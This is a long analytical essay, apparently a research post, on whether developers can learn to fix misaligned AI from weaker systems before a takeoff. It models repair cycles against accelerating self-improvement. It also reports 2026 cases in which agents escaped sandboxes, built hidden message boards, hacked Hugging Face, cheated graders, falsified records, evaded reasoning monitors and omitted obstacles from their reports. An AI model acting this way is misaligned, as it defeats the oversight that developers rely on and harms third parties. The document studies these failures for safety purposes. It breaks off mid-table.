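People often express this worry by saying that alignment has to work on the first try. This can mean that the first AI able to overpower humanity must be aligned, because nobody could correct it afterwards. It can also mean that developers can learn nothing useful from weaker systems beforehand. If the second claim were true, the case for learning from deployment would fail, but that claim doesn't follow from the first.

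Yudkowsky made the best-known statement of the first claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He allowed that human science might solve the problems if people had a century and could keep trying. He thought simple solutions that work might exist, but that developers would have to make the first critical attempt without knowing them. He compared this to the decades researchers spent building neural networks with complicated components before finding that a much simpler component worked better.

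In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often confused the claim that the first critical attempt at alignment must succeed with the claim that researchers can't learn from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepted the first claim, but he expected earlier experiments and failures to teach researchers a great deal, because they could study small-scale examples of misalignment and test their methods for understanding what happens inside a model.

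A critical attempt may be safe or dangerous depending on what people already know. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives two examples. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical attempt, because poison could be fatal, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. The moon landing succeeded on its first attempt because engineers had learned what they needed from less dangerous trials that were similar enough.

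Suppose developers get only one attempt to align the critical system, and have a 50 per cent chance of failing without any preparation. Lessons from weaker systems would reduce this to 2 per cent if they carried over. The overall chance of failure is then 6.8 per cent if the lessons have a 90 per cent chance of carrying over, and 40.4 per cent if they have a 20 per cent chance.

Yudkowsky revived the argument in 2026 with *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In the comments, his defenders said the question had always been whether people would learn enough, and one of them said the critics were arguing only that people would learn something. A reader on the other side agreed that the dispute was about how much people would learn, but pointed out that historical analogies can't determine how much knowledge will carry over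 from weaker AI systems to stronger ones.

The analogies show that one-shot problems vary. France built the Maginot Line before the Second World War and had no second chance when Germany got past it. One commenter observed that the German attack was also a single attempt, and that it worked. Another commenter gave an example closer to the economics of repair. By this account, at least two people in the Soviet Union had calculated how a reactor of the Chernobyl type could explode in the circumstances in which one later did. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive for such a risk and relied on a rule for the operators, but the control system didn't display a value the operators needed to follow it. If so, the flaw remained because of the cost of fixing it, not because nobody knew about it.

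Carlsmith also asks whether humanity could avoid a critical attempt altogether. He ties such an attempt to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of an AI system to disempower humanity if it tries. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has one, by keeping power widely distributed. But they would probably need powerful AI systems to restrain others, and the systems might then work together to disempower humanity. Even without coordinating, many could seek power at about the same time, perhaps because a war made success more likely for all of them. If the attempts came months apart, people would have a better chance of stopping one before the next began. Decker's method therefore depends on failures being both small enough and far enough apart for people to recover.

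Christiano's view is especially awkward for the claim about incentives because he believes in gradual progress and in learning from experiments, yet still thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". He considers this a much greater problem for institutions than for science. Researchers could learn what they need from weaker systems, but companies with satisfied customers might see no need to pay for the research.

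### Reasons to expect repairs to carry over

Optimists start from the premise that each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Christiano argues that no foreseeable method of building AI requires developers to align a weak system and then make it vastly more intelligent all at once, and that they can keep training it as its abilities increase. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that there are further reasons to think no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth.

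Small steps help most when developers can tell whether a repair has survived. A repair with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of 50 steps has only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving them all. If developers detect and correct nine out of ten losses as they occur, the chance of avoiding an uncorrected loss rises to about 95 per cent. If models learn to hide the losses, that chance falls back towards 61 per cent.

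A small increase in ability can also give a system many new opportunities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that problems seem particularly likely when systems become more powerful than people, because they then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

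Christiano's partial answer to the fear of hidden plans is that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training works against any model that conceals its abilities. This is a good reason to expect warning about what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning about their aims, since the AI in Bostrom's story performs better and better until it turns on its developers.

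Language models also give reason for optimism because they learn human concepts from human writing. Some earlier systems learned in ways quite unlike people. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to such a system. But language models have some grasp of words such as "helpful" and "harmful" before alignment training starts, so developers don't have to explain every value from scratch. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that a model trained on human writing "understands human values fairly innately now".

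That understanding probably reduces the risk of honest mistakes. A model that can explain why people dislike having electrodes in their brains won't install them by mistake. But it also helps a model predict what its graders will reward, which Cotra considers a condition for playing the training game. Human writing is also full of people who lie, compete and resist control, and Amodei believes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from it. If he is right, learning from text makes AI easier to instruct but also makes Alexander's comparison with a person more reasonable.

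Christiano's favourite analogy for training is animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both qualities throughout the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might plausibly stop working far beyond it. Unlike Alexander's demons, who acquired a grown man and punished him, a developer shapes a model from the beginning. The analogy supports confidence in repairs to systems of roughly human ability, but much less confidence in repairs to systems far above it.

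A small but growing body of research, which Alexander acknowledges in a footnote, also suggests that models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers don't carry bad habits learned there into other settings. He calls this great news and says it makes him less worried about any single badly built test than about training as a whole. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating on coding tasks did lead to other misbehaviour.

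Even if bad behaviour learned in one kind of work usually doesn't spread to others, good behaviour may not spread either. Suppose a model learns to cheat in one of ten kinds of work and to be honest in another. If neither behaviour spreads, the model's conduct in the other eight depends on whatever else it has learned. The optimistic argument therefore requires good behaviour to spread more than bad. Repairs by Anthropic's automated researchers gave some support for this by improving results on unseen tests, but only for faults the researchers already knew how to measure.

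### Observations that could settle the dispute

One of Decker's readers suggested that both sides expect future AI to be much like present AI, only smarter, but disagree about what present AI is like. Decker thinks present systems are aligned, so he expects future ones to be. His opponents think present systems don't reliably do what they know people want, and expect more intelligent systems to have the same flaw. If the reader is right, careful study of today's models could bring the two sides closer together.

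Cotra explains why ordinary experience won't be enough. Suppose weak models show a fault, researchers train it out, and it doesn't return in stronger ones. Optimists would expect this if repairs carried over, and pessimists would expect it if smarter models had learned to anticipate the tests. Nor can anyone safely give a model a real chance to take over the world to see if it does. Smaller experiments could still separate the two explanations:

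| Observation | If repairs carry over | If models learn concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Faults on closely monitored tasks | Become rare | Become rare |
| Faults when a model believes nobody is checking | Become about as rare | Remain common |
| A repaired fault in the next, stronger model | Stays rare | Returns in a form that is harder to notice |
| A harmful aim that researchers planted in a model | Disappears after ordinary training | Survives but rarely affects behaviour under supervision |

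The first row describes most of the evidence that a company gets by counting complaints. Getting the evidence in the other rows requires deliberate experiments, and for the second row researchers also need to know what the model believes. If the planted aims disappeared in model after model, including models that understood how developers would check them, Alexander's story would be much less convincing. If developers found models estimating their chance of detection before deciding whether to cheat, Decker's comparison with metal fatigue would be hard to defend.

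The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't fully fit either explanation. OpenAI's six models respected warnings more often in real work than in tests, whereas models that behaved well only when they suspected a test would be expected to do the opposite. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their own work, behaviour that has no parallel in aeroplane faults. Cotra warned that both sides could keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same results for years, and that an attempt to take power might be only months away by the time a model had clearly shown both the ability and the inclination to make one.

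## How many rounds of correction fit before a takeoff

A fix that would still work in a stronger system does not help if that system arrives before developers finish the fix. They might have years to find and correct faults if takeoff is slow, but only weeks if it is fast.

### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed in 2018 calling a takeoff slow if the world's yearly output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

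Christiano expected AGI to be preceded by a slightly worse version that would bring almost as much military power and almost as fast growth. But he wasn't certain, and has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 per cent.

There are few historical precedents for a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo looked for periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. His best candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, but records from then are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, though it had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. Kokotajlo doesn't count this case, because output had doubled earlier and then fallen between 1100 and 1300.

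*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses an example to show that a takeoff that just passes Christiano's test can still seem sudden. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1.2 per cent as much as people. Total output almost doubles over those four years, so this takeoff is on the border between slow and fast. But annual growth in those years is about 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent, so somebody watching only the economic statistics might notice nothing unusual until the second or third year.

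### Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In their exchange published in 2021, Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present, and "sooner" is true only relative to superintelligence. The time available for repairs is the interval between useful AI and overwhelming AI, which could be long or short whether both are near or far away.

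Yudkowsky also doubted that capable AI would show up in world output before the takeoff, because regulation and slow adoption may keep it out of wide use. A hospital can't let an AI system treat patients without approval, and a builder with better software still needs planning permission. The economy might therefore grow at its usual rate until a system became powerful enough to act without permission. By Christiano's test that takeoff would be fast, even if AI abilities had risen steadily for years.

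The case for learning from use is weaker if law or habit keeps strong systems out of most workplaces. Developers would then hear about few of the systems' faults from those workplaces, though their own staff could still use the systems for research. Programming has been an exception, since companies adopted coding agents quickly and faced little regulation.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether intelligence has thresholds. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, with much the same structure, made civilisation possible. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of their systems useful. He would therefore expect fewer large gains just beyond the latest model. The success of AI products since 2021 fits Christiano's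 view better, though it doesn't rule out a threshold at some higher level.

Christiano believes in gradual progress but is still worried. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

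### How acceleration uses up the time

World output is a poor clock for repairs, because a developer has to keep up with its own next model and not with the economy. A simple calculation shows what happens when AI systems do all the research on AI software. Suppose the quality of the software grows as a power of all the research done so far:

quality = (cumulative research)^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If *r* is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as good. The smaller *r* is, the faster good ideas become harder to find.

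Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before. But software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, every doubling is quicker than the last, and the times add up to a finite total:

total time = first doubling / (1 − 2^−(1 − 1/*r*))

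As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes four months and a repair cycle takes three.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Total time | Complete repair cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | The same | No limit | No limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 37 months | 12 |
| 1.47 | 20% shorter | 20 months | 6 |

When *r* is 1.47, the software is 512 times as good after nine doublings, and less than one repair cycle is left. The formula gives infinite quality at the end of the 20 months. No real system could reach that, so the 20 months are better understood as the time by which some factor outside the formula must have limited growth.

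Six repair cycles may not be enough, because the system changes more during each cycle than during the one before. The next table shows how many times better the software becomes during a single three-month repair.

| Repair | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Second | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Third | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
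| Sixth | 1.7 | 2.4 | 16 |

The first three columns of repairs look much alike at the start, so a developer couldn't easily tell from early experience which column it was in. With *r* at 1.47, the sixth repair corrects a fault that staff found in a system one sixteenth as good as the one receiving it. Developers would need far more confidence that the sixth repair carries over than they would for the first.

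### Chips, experiments and faster repairs

This leaves out the supply of chips, the time experiments take, and the help AI systems could give with the repairs, so none of it is a forecast.

Suppose computing power is fixed, and doubling the quality of the software raises total research effort by only about 41 per cent (the square root of 2) because experiments must wait for chips. Even with *r* at 1.47, progress would then slow, with each doubling taking about 13 per cent longer than the last. But the supply of chips might not stay fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish the software loop from two others, one in which AI helps design better chips and one in which it helps produce more of them.

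Each pass through the loop also takes time, because developers have to train a new model before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards a vertical line, as in the illustration, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that has been neglected. Which kind of growth occurs depends heavily on how long each pass takes.

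If no doubling can take less than a month, progress with *r* at 1.47 reaches that floor after about seven doublings and continues at one doubling a month. The 20-month limit no longer applies, but a three-month repair would still end on a system eight times as good as the one it began on.

Faster repairs would help developers more. Suppose two months of each three-month repair cycle are work that speeds up as the software improves, and the other month is spent watching the system in use, which doesn't speed up. Then 14 cycles fit into the 20 months instead of six. If the whole cycle speeds up in proportion, developers never run out of cycles. Anthropic's automated researchers, which tested remedies for known faults within 48 hours, are early evidence that some of this work can go much faster. Developers can also assign more people to the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports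 that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026.

Learning from deployment depends on the month of watching. Faster research doesn't make customers meet rare faults any sooner. A traveller, for example, still finds out about a failed booking on the day of the flight. A developer could shorten this stage by simulating use, but it would then have to imagine the conditions in which a fault appears. As research accelerates, real use contributes less to each repair unless developers wait for it.

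### Estimates of *r*

Whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knows which it is. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research might well be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled how far the acceleration might go before software approached its physical limits. Their central estimate of *r* is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

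If three years of AI progress happened in one year, developers would have time for four three-month repair cycles instead of twelve. The estimates deserve caution because Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on the same earlier measurements as Eth and Davidson, so the two papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to calculate the return to research from two growth rates:

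*r* = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The growth rates in the formula are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

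We can make a rough calculation from the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. If staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows 3.3-fold, and staff account for a third of research effort, then effort triples each year. The implied value of *r* depends on which estimate of efficiency we use.

| Estimated gain in efficiency per year | Implied *r* | Total time in the illustration |
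|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | No limit |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | No limit |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 13 months |

The first two estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, while the other two cover the whole process of building a model. All four are serious attempts to measure the same kind of progress, yet two of them imply that a developer would have unlimited time, and another implies time for only four repairs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how fast their efficiency is growing and how they divide their research spending, which would narrow the range of estimates considerably.

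### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether progress could already accelerate by itself, before full automation and without more staff or chips. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

*r* × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1

The last two numbers in the illustration are both 1, so the result depends only on *r*. At present, the second of these is below 1 because people still do much of the research.

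They estimate that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a gain of 9 per cent per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while a gain of 15 per cent multiplies it by 4. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but that the effect is growing and could reach the threshold soon.

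Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, stressed how uncertain this is in a note METR (2026) published in July. They called the paper's calibration very loose and a first draft. They also considered reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, such as a shortage of data or chips, and found none of the evidence overwhelming.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas by Cunningham and colleagues' figures it has roughly 60 per cent of the necessary strength. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also disputes that a million copies of a model would do the work of a million researchers. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents solves many problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. If he is right, forecasts based on the number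 of copies exaggerate the acceleration. He admits that there is little experimental data and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeed on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't improve limit the total gain. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its speed.

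Software could still improve faster than the developer can repair it during a temporary spurt. If progress followed the 1.47 column and stopped after five doublings, the software would be 32 times as good in just over 13 months, and the developer would have finished four repairs in that time.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might rapidly become better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at most other work. This would be a problem for the six-step argument, because customers would see steady progress and a manageable number of faults while the systems inside the company changed much faster. The developer would learn little about an agent redesigning the training process from a law firm's complaints about its AI assistant.

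### What METR found at Anthropic

More recently, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The finding rests partly on the models' benchmark scores, which had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

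This doesn't refute Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can double its pace without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, particularly while it is adding computing power, as Anthropic was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He added that METR expects the pace could, by default, accelerate further.

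But even a single increase in pace leaves less time for repairs. If the first doubling in the illustration took two months instead of four, the 20 months would become ten, enough for three repairs instead of six. Rodriguez draws the same conclusion about safety checks, since developers have less time to examine each successive model before it helps build the next.

Outside checks can also arrive late. Anthropic has promised to take specific steps on security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its progress, and it reported in August 2026 that its models had not reached that point. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost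 four months after 15 July. In the illustration, that delay is longer than a whole repair cycle and almost as long as the first doubling.

### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a much sharper acceleration that they define as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Their co-authors on *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and senior staff at Microsoft.

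They reason that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but automation could add the equivalent of millions because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. Their definition of an intelligence explosion is less demanding than that of Cunningham and colleagues, which requires ability to become infinite in a finite time.

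InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, and that the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, so the signatories were not predicting one. Naam's argument about copies disputes the step from millions of agents to the equivalent of millions of researchers, and the paper's summary includes no measurement that settles the question. Still, people who have seen their companies' internal results consider the danger serious enough to ask for constraints on their own employers.

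One of their proposals is to limit how fast AI's abilities grow. In the illustration, a rule that no model may be more than twice as good as the model of six months earlier would guarantee two three-month repair cycles for every doubling, whatever the value of *r*. Regulators would need a trustworthy measure of ability to enforce it. They would also have to apply the rule to models that developers use only internally, which is why Chan and colleagues also want auditors inside the companies.

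### How quickly tasks are getting longer

METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of AI agents' progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In June, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

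An 89-day doubling time is almost exactly as long as the illustration's three-month repair cycle. At that pace, if a developer found a fault in a system that could do a day's work, its systems would be able to do two days' work by the time it finished the repair. Larger training runs also lengthen the tasks that models can do, so this doubling isn't the same as a doubling of software quality.

In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring, and since then it has been impossible to tell clearly from this measure whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. The 50 per cent success rate used for these horizons is also a low standard for a system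 that developers might trust to work alone.

If the trend continued from 16 hours, models would reach tasks that take a skilled person a month, about 160 hours, after 3.3 more doublings. That would take about ten months at the 89-day rate, 13 months at Anthropic's rate and 23 months at the older one, which leaves time for three, four or seven repairs respectively. Longer tasks may also make each repair slower. A developer can't tell whether an agent will finish a long project honestly until the agent has finished one, and checking a month of its work takes longer than checking an hour.

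### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

A slow takeoff seems better for alignment because it leaves time for more repairs, but developers will make them only if they are willing to wait, and gradual progress may make waiting harder. When each model is visibly more profitable than the last, more companies enter the market, investors give them more money, and governments start to see AI as a source of national power, so the leading developer has many rivals close behind.

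A developer that refuses to be overtaken can use only the smaller of two amounts of time:

usable time = min(time left before takeoff ends, lead over the nearest rival)

Suppose a takeoff lasts 37 months, as in the illustration with *r* at 1.2, and the leader is one month ahead. The leader would lose first place if it delayed its next model to finish even one three-month repair. In a sudden 12-month takeoff, a developer with a secret nine-month lead could finish three such repairs, so the faster takeoff is safer on these numbers.

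The comparison is unfair to slow takeoff in some ways. A developer with a secret lead might use it to get further ahead, and few outsiders could notice its mistakes. With many developers, each can learn from the failures that the others publish. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A company or government that believed this would have a strong reason to race before a fast takeoff began.

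A slow takeoff also gives governments and developers time to agree on rules before the danger is greatest. If every developer has to wait until its repairs are finished, a one-month lead no longer limits how long any of them can spend on repairs, and all twelve cycles in the 37-month example become usable. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a leading developer will sometimes stop on its own. But unless its rivals stop too, competition can take away the extra time that a gradual takeoff gives developers to fix their systems.

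## How developers responded to the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after agents broke through limits set for them. Four of the year's cases are documented in enough detail to follow from the first fault through the repair and what happened afterward. Most of the details come from the two companies, which investigated their own mistakes and decided what to publish.

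### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI gave some of its staff early access to a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it was far more persistent than earlier models, which gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox. In one internal test, it was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but the public contest it was working on called for entries on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and submitted an entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

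OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to the system while it worked on a repair, so the shutdown hurt the company itself. Mowshowitz quotes an employee who said that staff loved the system and that taking it down had held back the company's own acceleration. The employee thought this was a good sign for safety.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did no harm only because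 it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, it said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The behaviour behind the July breach had begun two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company was training several research models and intended many of the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a software store that they all used. Two weeks later, an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same store. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know that the agents had created a message board, or why it mattered.

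On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. The security team removed exposed passwords, blocked one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The team had repaired the software without recognising that the agents would look for another way through it.

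The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents. According to Financial Express, OpenAI says it had discovered 55 days earlier, on 25 May, that agents were exchanging messages through the store.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI has acknowledged that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. According to CyberScoop, it later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. For the third step of the argument, this means somebody can notice a fault without the developer recognising what it is.

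OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the request covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July, so the account of why detection took so long comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved before. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They had read that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the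 grader did not check this, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

When OpenAI reviewed the training of the main model involved, it found that the model had tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often as one training run went on, and that training had rewarded these attempts. Agents that were supposed to work alone had also sent each other more messages. The records contained evidence of the fault while the model was still in training, but OpenAI gathered much of it only later, using monitors it had improved with lessons from the breach.

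OpenAI locked away the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also paused training of its upcoming model Astra for two weeks and held back a larger training run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Astra's abilities were another reason for these measures, besides the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for the new safeguards.

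### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Its partners were running the models without their usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, and somebody had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

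The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar, who had questioned Anthropic, pointed out that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that its systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic also says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

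Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, which Nolan (2026) described as the second such pause by a leading developer. Anthropic had resumed most of the work by the end of August, using software that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. It modified this software for training so that models would not learn to evade it.

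Anthropic made some of its most expensive repairs before anyone knew of the incidents. In February, staff discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

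This work shows that a developer will sometimes fix problems without a scandal. But the work was incomplete, and models continued to train on some faulty environments because human reviewers had dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents that occurred. Its experiment with deliberately flawed training supports this suspicion but does not prove it.

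### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned product because of the kind of fault the six-step argument is about, before any customer had encountered the fault.

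But the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the company's own tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

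These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the fault that held back GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, especially since the model has become better at recognising tests, but the scores can't confirm it.

| Case | Where the fault appeared | Who noticed | Main cost to the developer | Repair | Similar fault later? |
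|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Internal use and testing | OpenAI | Staff lost access for a time | New tests, further training, closer monitoring | Nothing serious in that model, by OpenAI's account |
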